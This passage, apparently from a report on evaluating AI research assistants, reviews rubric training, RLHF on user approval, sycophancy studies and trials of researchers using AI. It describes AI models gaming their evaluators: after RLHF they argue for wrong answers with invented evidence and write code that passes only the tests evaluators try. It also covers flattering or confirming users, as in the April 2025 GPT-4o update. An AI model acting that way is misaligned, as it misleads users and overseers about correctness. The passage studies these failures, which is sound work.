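| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Criteria written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
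| Criteria written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Every rubric raised scores on ScholarQA-CS2 by 7 to 10 points, but scores on the other three benchmarks nearly always fell. A team that tracked only ScholarQA-CS2 would have missed these declines. The models were trained only on questions about scientific literature, which may explain the declines on health and general topics, but scores also fell on ResearchQA, which consists of scholarly questions. Half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score depends on citations, so a model can raise its score without writing better content.

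Longer training with evolving criteria and a wider range of questions worked much better, raising all four scores by 6 to 16 points, though the evolving criteria contributed at most about 2 points on average. The final model averaged 65.6, compared with 65.8 for GPT-5 with search and 57.0 for Gemini 3 Pro with search, at a small fraction of the cost of OpenAI's deep research tool.

These four benchmarks also rely on rubrics, so the model may partly have learned to do well on rubrics in general. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts on another test of 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. Their model remained competitive at supporting its claims and relating its sources to one another. But the GPT-5 and Gemini systems recovered more of the facts that the experts listed as the correct answer, even though the Gemini system had scored almost nine points lower than Shao and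 colleagues' model on the four benchmarks.

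## What happens when models are trained on user approval

Rubrics take experts' time to write, whereas users' ratings arrive every day at almost no cost. To train on these ratings, a company collects many cases in which a user picked one of two answers, trains a reward model to give the picked answer the higher score, and uses those scores for reinforcement learning. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model has no information about why users picked an answer, so if they tend to pick answers that agree with them, the language model will learn to agree with users.

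### Higher approval without better answers

Gao and colleagues produced their overoptimisation curves using a model in place of human raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human raters questions with known answers to compare the raters' approval with correctness.

In the first task, a language model read a passage of nearly 4,000 words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a short program, which they could run. They earned more money for a correct judgement than for a wrong one.

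The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots, and the other from people's judgements of similar arguments. They had too few ratings of programs to train a third reward model, so they imitated the evaluators' habits. Because the evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest ones.

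| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

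Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. If it had not changed at all, the approval and error figures would imply that wrong answers accounted for about 8.4 points of the 9.4-point gain in approval in the first row, and nearly all of the 14.3-point gain in programming. In the second row, evaluators also rejected more correct answers than before, and their error rate of 58.5% was higher than the 50% expected from random guessing.

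Training made the model's answers harder to judge. The evaluators had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the mistake away. After training, it argued consistently for wrong answers and backed them with better-chosen or more convincingly invented evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed every test an evaluator thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test.

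To check whether the training itself was faulty, Wen and colleagues trained the models again and rewarded them only for correct answers or for programs that passed all the tests. This time correctness improved, and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the flawed rewards. But approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because this training did not reward the models for explaining their answers well. A company that compared the models by approval would therefore have tended to choose those whose correctness had not improved.

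The models had only about 7 billion parameters. Current models would get many more of these questions right, but the experiment gives no reason to think that users would find their remaining errors any easier to spot after the same training.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained in unusual detail how this had happened.

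OpenAI trains its models on a combination of rewards, including rewards for correct, helpful and safe answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed the use of memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

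The update then passed OpenAI's tests. The offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none that OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. In the A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The model had also been trained partly on thumbs-up ratings, so an overly agreeable model could do well in both training and testing.

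Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mainly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed a few people's impressions against good test results and decided to launch.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

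After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned an extra trial phase with volunteers for some launches.

OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward. The company called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs data. The evidence about the tests is stronger, because the company already had the results when it released the model.

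### What users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, or in which users left moral judgements or important personal decisions to Claude. Conversations where any of these risks was moderate or severe received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

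However, approval was well below the baseline when conversations contained signs that users had acted on distorted value judgements or in ways that did not reflect their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude had drafted and regretted it immediately. The method partly explains this result, since expressions of regret were among the signs that the classifier looked for. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, probably because they didn't know that the beliefs were false. A reader misled by a research report would also be unaware that their beliefs were false.

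The ratings show only a correlation, so they do not establish how users would have judged a different answer. Users also rated whole conversations, and those who leave ratings may differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit risky responses, and used the preference model to pick the best. Selecting answers this way did not change the share of risky answers much. A carefully built reward model therefore need not copy the bias in raw thumbs data, but this one did not correct the problem either.

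Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which rules out the explanation that some users simply rate everything more generously. One version had no instructions, an "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and remain respectful, and two sycophantic versions had to be mildly or strongly agreeable. Participants discussed three policy questions with their assigned version, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

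All four versions did about equally well on a test of general knowledge, but they differed when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended with 81.9% correct answers, the version without special instructions with 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7%. But on a five-point scale, people rated the objective version lower than the version without special instructions, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust.

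Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may also have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. If tone was the problem, a company could fix it without giving up accuracy.

The sycophantic versions scored no higher on user approval than the uninstructed one, which already sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. In this study, a company would have gained no approval by making the model more agreeable and would have lost approval by choosing the more accurate version.

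### How agreement affects reasoning

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested whether users who enjoy an agreeable assistant still reason well. They adapted a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences. The rule was any three increasing numbers. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of 29 participants got it right on their first attempt. People typically guessed a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two, and tested it with sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. These sequences also fitted the true rule, so they could not reveal the mistake.

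In the new version, the true rule was that all three numbers must be even, and an AI agent based on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers varied how the agent chose the sequences, which were all meant to satisfy the true rule.

| How the agent chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
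|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed agent had much the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule. With random sequences, five times as many found it. Most still failed, but they became far less sure of their wrong answers.

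Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen to a perfectly rational person who has a mistaken idea of where the examples come from. Suppose a participant thinks two rules are equally likely: "even numbers that go up by two", which allows 10 sequences, and "any even numbers", which allows 1,000. If the agent drew its examples at random from the sequences that the true rule allows, 8-10-12 would have a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/1,000 under the broad one. Bayes' theorem would then give

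P(narrow rule | 8-10-12) = (0.5 × 1/10) / (0.5 × 1/10 + 0.5 × 1/1,000) = 99%

But if the agent chose 8-10-12 because the participant had just suggested the narrow rule, it would have shown that sequence whichever rule was true. The example is then no evidence for either rule, and the participant's confidence should stay at 50%.

The researchers also prove that such examples leave the average belief in a large group unchanged if each person's chance of stating a hypothesis equals the probability they assign to it. In the example, half of the participants suggest the narrow rule and become 99% sure of it. The other half suggest the broad rule, and nearly all of them see a sequence that excludes the narrow one. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, although almost everyone is now very sure and half of them are wrong.

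Another group had an agent that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8% found the rule, so flattery did not make discovery rarer than with the uninstructed agent. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more, and may also explain why random sequences worked better than contradictory ones. A sequence such as 2-8-14 refutes "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up in equal steps", so a participant could move from one narrow guess to the next.

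Some of the comparisons are uncertain. The difference in discovery between examples that fitted the guess and examples that contradicted it could be due to chance, though the difference in confidence was clear. The researchers had not planned to compare the uninstructed agent with random sequences, but the 23.6-point gap is too large to dismiss. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the agent confirmed).

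Batista and Griffiths consider it possible that training on approval made GPT-5.1 behave this way, but the experiment doesn't show that it did. The model may also have treated a stated guess as a request for matching examples, or continued the conversation consistently.

Agreement can also harm practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices debugged machine learning systems with the help of a language model. When the model was highly sycophantic, it reinforced their misconceptions, and they relied on it too much and did poorly. Most of them didn't notice the sycophancy, so their ratings probably wouldn't have revealed it.

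Not every study has found such harm. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their opinion roughly 37% of the time, about equally often with all four versions of the assistant. They were more likely to lose confidence with the objective version (in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the uninstructed version). Another 198 people used the assistants for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions. These tasks were less likely to expose bad reasoning, because the policy questions had no correct answer and an email complaining about noisy neighbours is fairly easy to write.

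### From chat assistants to research tools

Most of this evidence comes from general chat assistants, and the rest from small models trained for an experiment. None of these studies trained a research assistant on its users' ratings and then checked its reports, so any conclusion about research assistants is an inference.

Research reports are almost certainly hard to check too. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had one passage to read, one yes-or-no judgement to make and a financial incentive to get it right. Someone reading a report on microplastics has dozens of sources to check and many claims to judge. Wrong answers that training has made more persuasive should mislead her at least as easily, unless she already knows the literature.

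Research tools also run a realistic risk of searching for evidence that fits the user's view. People often put their hypothesis into a search, for example by asking about the health risks of caffeine instead of its effects, and Batista and Griffiths cite research showing that people don't notice this bias. A worried parent might ask why microplastics harm unborn babies. If the tool searches for papers on harm and finds twelve, she may count them as twelve independent pieces of evidence, even though her wording helped select them. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found this kind of behaviour in GPT-5 deep research, which argued for whichever side the question favoured.

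A tool that gathers evidence by itself can make mistakes even when it has no user to please. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), language models played 1,200 games in which they proposed tests to discover a hidden rule. Models that mostly proposed tests they expected to fit their current guess were much less likely to find the rule. This is a correlation, and such tests are sometimes the most informative. But the result suggests that removing sycophancy would not be enough to make a research agent look for contrary evidence.

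Other findings apply less directly. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, conversations about relationships were the most likely to distort users' beliefs, judgements or actions, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development. Many research questions are more like those about software, but the parent's question would fall under health and wellness, where the rate was about 5%.

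Makers of research tools also have alternatives to training on user approval. They can reward correct answers to questions with known solutions, as in the control experiment, or use rubrics for open-ended reports, though training against rubrics has shown weaknesses too. If they use ratings, specialists' ratings should be safer, since the researchers who voted on SciArena marked down citations that didn't support the text. Even a maker that never uses ratings can be affected, because research tools often run on the same general models as chatbots and may behave in similar ways.

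### Assistants that remember the user

Many assistants now keep notes on their users. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, who both work in services for academic publishing, are concerned about what this means for research. They argue in a September 2026 opinion essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about scholarly publishing, that a personalised assistant may begin by learning how long a researcher likes her summaries to be and end up choosing evidence and counterarguments that suit her assumptions.

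Personalisation usually works by adding saved memories, instructions and earlier conversations to each new request, not by retraining the model. If a researcher once told her assistant that she suspected microplastics of causing premature birth, the software may attach a note of that suspicion to every later question on the subject. Even if she words a question neutrally, the answer can be slanted towards her view. Staiman and Zhou point out that searching the literature doesn't solve this, because the assistant may also use the researcher's assumptions to write its searches, rank the results and summarise mixed findings.

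Their essay makes an argument without testing research tools, but it cites some evidence from general assistants. A 2026 study used two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' answers with and without information about the user. The information often made the models more agreeable, and short summaries of the user's profile had the largest effect in three of the five models. One model showed no significant change. OpenAI had also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

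A researcher can test her assistant by asking it the same question in her usual account and in a temporary chat without memory. If only the tone and layout differ, the personalisation is probably harmless, but if the sources or conclusions differ, she should find out why. The Scholarly Kitchen essay also recommends that researchers ask a question before revealing the answer they hope for, and suggests that developers store users' style preferences separately from their beliefs.

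One reader objected in the comments that strong personal biases have always driven science, and that they do little damage as long as researchers' biases differ. This is a reasonable defence of personalised tools in a field where colleagues criticise each other's work. But those differences do little to protect an executive or a parent who reads a report alone and acts on it.

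## Experiments with people who use AI in research

Ratings, audits and benchmarks measure the quality of an answer soon after a tool produces it. Researchers can also give AI help to some people and not to others, then follow the work to a finished project, a revised manuscript or a forecast whose outcome is known. Some of these experiments recorded both an early, convenient measure and a later one closer to research value, and the two often disagreed.

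### Research ideas before and after the work

In an earlier experiment at Stanford, expert reviewers scored research ideas from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human experts. But the reviewers had to guess whether the proposed methods would work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested those guesses by having 43 researchers carry out the ideas.

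The ideas were about language models, and most proposed new ways of prompting. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen worked on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects from 1 to 10.

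| Measure | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower as finished projects. Their overall score went from 0.79 points above the human ideas' score to 0.56 points below it. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure.

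The AI ideas lost their lead, but the experiment doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. The human ideas were significantly better on everything except novelty when each of the 181 reviews was counted separately, but none of the final differences was statistically significant when each idea was counted as one observation. Counting by idea is safer because all the reviews of a project reflect the same luck and mistakes.

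The main reason seems to be that reviewers of the proposals had to imagine the results. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that some methods had barely worked. They also noticed problems that almost nobody had raised about the proposals, such as high computing costs or missing comparisons with established methods.

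The AI ideas also tended to include studies that the researchers couldn't afford. One included ratings of a model's answers by native speakers and cultural experts, which a reviewer of the proposal thought could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the answers by hand. Researchers dropped the proposed human evaluation from six of the 24 AI ideas and from none of the human ideas. But the gap remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

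Uneven effort might explain some of the gap, since researchers spent an average of 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas. However, those working on AI ideas knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups nearly the same scores for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Of the 23 other people who signed up but didn't finish, only one stopped because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

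Proposal scores also correlated only weakly with the final scores in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to become less exciting projects. A company that trained an idea generator on reviewers' proposal scores might therefore teach it to propose expensive human studies. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past projects instead.

The final scores are still opinions about short papers, and they don't measure whether the findings would hold up. All the ideas came from one field, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the gap could be much larger or smaller for newer models or for laboratory science.

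Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a related problem in a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained an idea as its authors had carried it out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the final texts rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and access to the literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better, but nobody had tested them.

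### AI feedback on 31,020 manuscripts

Researchers often post papers on the online archive arXiv before peer review, and they can replace them with revised versions later. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, used these revisions to test whether authors act on AI feedback. They randomly divided 31,020 papers from the first half of 2024 into two groups. For 15,542 papers, authors received an email with a private link to comments, suggestions for a new title and a grammar check. For the other 15,478, authors received nothing.

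Over the next month, papers in the feedback group averaged 0.044 revisions and papers in the control group averaged 0.039. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The whole feedback group produced fewer than 80 extra revisions. The effect on authors who read the comments was probably larger, since the average includes those who ignored the email.

The email alone may have reminded some authors to finish a revision they had already planned. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, partly because authors in the feedback group later used AI more in their own writing. Among authors with little sign of earlier AI use, detection software estimated that AI had written 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts, compared with 14.2% in the control group. But an email about an AI tool could make people curious about AI even if the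 tool's comments were useless.

A revision shows that an author did some work, but not that the paper improved. The revision count rises by one when an author corrects a faulty equation, and also when an author weakens a sound claim because the AI misread it. It doesn't rise when an author checks the comments carefully and rightly rejects them all.

Wang and colleagues therefore used software to compare the old and new versions and separate substantive changes from corrections to language, typing errors and formatting. The two groups hardly differed in surface edits, but authors who had received feedback made substantive changes somewhat more often, including changes about ethics and novelty. This makes it less likely that the emails merely prompted people to fix typing errors. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers describe the increases as "directional", a weaker claim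 than statistical significance. The analysis also can't show whether the changes improved the papers, since a new paragraph on ethics, for example, need not make a paper more accurate.

Experts could settle this by comparing the old and new versions without knowing which authors had received feedback. The two groups posted only about 1,300 revisions between them, so a fairly small team could assess a useful sample.

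The effect was clearest among authors who may have few colleagues to ask for comments. Revisions rose by 19.9% for papers from outside English-speaking countries, 18.9% for early-career authors, 20.2% for authors with a low h-index (a measure based on how often a researcher's papers are cited), and 26.4% for papers with few references. There was no clear effect in the opposite groups. If the feedback is sound, it would help the people who need it most, but a junior researcher with nobody to consult may also find it hardest to recognise a mistaken comment.

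### What conference authors thought of AI feedback

AI feedback looks far more successful in surveys than in revision counts. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 92.1% of respondents to a survey at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) said they would use the tool again, while 73.3% rated its feedback "very" or "mostly" helpful. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) misreports the 92.1% as the share of participants in pilots at two computer science conferences, including ICML, who found the feedback helpful.

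The tool was Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections, uses Gemini models to look for errors in each, and combines their comments. In January 2026, authors could run it on their papers before the ICML deadline, and reviewers never saw the results. It processed about 4,500 papers. The survey received 869 responses, so it covered fewer than one in five of those papers. Authors who liked the tool may have been more willing to answer, and there was no comparison group.

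Google tried an earlier version in late 2025 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), where papers consist largely of proofs. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) gives results for both pilots.

| Survey answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use PAT again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
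| Feedback mostly or all grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| PAT found substantive gaps in the theory | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments because of PAT | not given | 31% |

The 90.7% for ICML conflicts with the 73.3% in the retrospective, and the smaller number of responses can't explain the difference. In the full survey, 73.3% of 869 respondents is about 637 people. In the subset, 90.7% of 733 is about 665 people, but a subset can't contain more satisfied people than the whole group. Either the two figures are based on different definitions of "helpful" or one of them is wrong.

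The STOC figure also has several versions. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reported that 97% of respondents who let Google publish their answers found the feedback helpful. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR, two other machine learning conferences that offered the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to their authors, both reported 94%.

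Whichever figures are right, respondents were much more satisfied with PAT than confident in its facts. If every STOC respondent answered both questions, at least 41% would use PAT again even though they didn't find its feedback mostly grounded. That can be sensible, because an author who spends an hour dismissing false alarms still gains a great deal if she then finds a fatal error in her proof, and STOC authors know their proofs well enough to tell false alarms from real errors. Willingness to use the tool again is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate.

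The last two rows come closer to measuring research value because they concern specific problems and actual work. The survey counted a gap in the theory only if it took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, the 35.4% is a share of authors whose papers contained theory, and the 31% is a share of authors whose papers contained experiments. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows whether the corrected proofs were right or the new experiments were worth running.

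Google also tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers whose authors had later corrected or retracted them. PAT found 26 of the 29 known errors, while a single request to the same Gemini model found 16. This result doesn't include false alarms, which were among the most common complaints in the pilots, and it comes from a newer model than the one the conference authors used.

Wu compared AI comments with those of human reviewers on 20 computer architecture submissions. On average, the AI matched 85% of the concerns the human reviewers raised. It wrote about 94 comments per paper, of which 29 matched nothing in the human reviews, though some of these may have been real problems that the reviewers missed. Accepted and rejected papers did not differ on either measure, but only a large difference would have been visible with 20 papers.

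NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* depends less on users' satisfaction. Volunteer reviewers work under different conditions, including one with structured guidance on how to use a language model and one with very little. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, then assess the reviews without knowing which condition each was written under. The chairs may still prefer reviews that merely sound thorough, but they are not rating a tool they have just used.

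### Felt and measured speed

Elicit's evaluators had to guess how many hours its reports would save them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checked similar guesses about programming work in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

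The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they believed it had shortened their work by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. It is much clearer that the developers misjudged their speed, even though they had just worked both with and without AI.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the results had moved towards a speed-up. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and did not submit tasks they expected it to help with most. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger. Trials of AI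 research assistants will have the same selection problem once researchers refuse to be in a control group.

The first trial is no longer good evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers, but it is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported time savings. People using AI research assistants may misjudge their savings by more or by less than the programmers did. A programming task ends when the code works and somebody accepts it, whereas a researcher decides for herself when she has checked a report enough.

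### Depth of learning and accuracy of forecasts

People can also learn less when they work faster. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. Participants learned about an everyday topic, such as how to start a vegetable garden, from either a language model's summary or ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else.

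Participants who had used a language model reported shallower knowledge, even when its summary came with links to web pages. They also wrote shorter and less original advice, which readers were less likely to follow. Melumad and Yun argue that people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves, which is the work a deep research tool does for them.

Written advice is an indirect measure of understanding. The people who had used a language model felt less invested in their advice, so some may have written less than they knew. The topics were also much easier than a scientific literature, where a newcomer working only from web links might learn very little. A closer test for research assistants would be to ask users a week later to explain why the studies on a question disagree.

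For some questions, researchers can wait and see who was right. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with the help of a language model. One group's assistant was instructed to follow the habits of exceptionally good forecasters. Another group's was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group used a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

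Once the answers were known, the researchers could score the forecasts without asking anyone for an opinion. A common method is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Confident language doesn't affect the score, but overconfident probabilities make it worse on average.

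Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. This is among the better evidence that a language model can improve people's conclusions as well as their opinion of the tool. Surprisingly, the overconfident assistant helped about as much as the careful one. However, one question influenced the results unusually strongly. Without it, the careful assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Six questions are too few to be sure which comparison is more typical.

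Forecasting can't replace other measures of research value. It works only for questions that will have a clear answer in the near future, which excludes most questions about causes or long-term health effects. People can also forecast well by copying the assistant's number without understanding the reasons for it. But the maker of a research assistant could collect users' forecasts on suitable questions and check whether the highest-rated versions of the assistant also lead to the most accurate forecasts.

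### Two small case studies

Randomised trials rarely follow a team through an entire research project. Two case studies from 2026 followed teams from an initial question to a draft, but neither had a comparison group.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 climate scientists used a Gemini-based writing assistant to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat across the Atlantic. The assistant proposed an outline and drafted the sections. Over five weeks, the scientists produced 104 versions of the text, ending with a report of about 8,000 words. The software recorded 46.5 hours of work, not counting any reading and checking outside the tool.

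All 13 scientists said that the assistant had made them at least two to three times faster. They estimated that such a report would normally take 100 to 200 hours, which implies a speed-up of about two to four times. Yet four of them reported a speed-up of more than ten times, which would mean over 465 hours without AI. Some may have been thinking only of their own share of the work, but the answers are too inconsistent to treat as a measurement. Nobody wrote a comparable report without the assistant. The scientists also co-authored the paper with staff from Google DeepMind, which developed the tool.

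The scientists' changes to the draft are more informative than the estimates of speed. The assistant had claimed full scientific consensus that the circulation was weakening, and the scientists contradicted this. They also lowered the stated confidence, from medium to low, that humans had caused the weakening, and added evidence that the circulation had been more stable than the draft suggested. A casual reader would probably have missed the draft's overconfidence and its omission of contrary findings.

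Buck and colleagues also report that the scientists kept 93.9% of the draft, and take this as a sign of its high quality. The figure counts a sentence as kept if the final report expresses the same theme, even if the scientists significantly improved the wording or content, so retention can be high even when they made important corrections. By the same method, 58.3% of the sentences in the final report were new material from the scientists. Eight of the 13 scientists noticed the assistant being sycophantic, and none trusted it fully.

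Unlike these scientists, the participants in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) had very little time to correct the AI's work. Twelve AI researchers in three teams had 100 minutes to turn a question into an empirical paper, using assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. An observer in each team noted what its members did with the AI's output.

The observers logged 33 interactions with AI. The teams accepted one output as it was, modified five and openly rejected none. The observers recorded no decision for the other 27 (82%). Sankaran and Banerjee warn against concluding that the teams used these outputs without checking them, because people may have evaluated them privately or the observers may have been too busy to record what happened.

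The participants' own comments are better evidence that the teams checked the AI's work less well. All three teams said they had struggled to take in what the AI produced, and two admitted that they had gone ahead without vetting it. One team stopped using AI when designing its experiment. On another, one member received a summary from Claude full of unexplained abbreviations that the rest of the team couldn't follow. When asked what they would change, the teams said they wanted to work through the stages together instead of in parallel, and none wanted a stronger model.

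An automated system received the same problem and produced a complete draft in the time that remained, without human help. It did very well by output, but nobody independently scored the quality of its draft or of the teams' work, so the sprint can't show which was better. The sprint also can't separate the effect of AI from that of the deadline, because no team worked without AI or with more time.

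## Usage logs and online experiments as evidence of value

Trials follow a limited number of people for a limited time, whereas a deployed tool can record what all its users do for years. Its maker can also A/B test almost any change to see how it affects what users do. The results are hard to interpret because users may do the same thing for opposite reasons.

### What researchers did on Asta

Haddad and colleagues released logs from February to August 2025 of 258,935 queries and 432,059 clicks and other actions on Asta, from users who had agreed to share them. Asta offered two tools, a paper finder that returns a ranked list of papers with a note on each one's relevance, and a report writer that produces a cited report in collapsible sections.

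Queries averaged 17 words on the paper finder and 37 on the report writer, compared with about 5 on Semantic Scholar. Some users pasted paragraphs from their drafts or asked for a complete methods section. But the most common request was for a broad overview of a topic, at 65% of queries on the paper finder and 52% on the report writer.

Most of the behaviour in the logs has at least two plausible explanations:

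| Behaviour | Favourable reading | Unfavourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Users wrote long queries and pasted in drafts | They trusted Asta with real work | They wanted Asta to do their thinking |
| 50.5% of the report writer's users reopened an old report, with a median gap of about four hours | The report was a useful reference | They hadn't understood it the first time |
| 18.8% of them submitted nearly the same query again, with a median gap of 16 minutes | They were refining their question | The first report missed the point |
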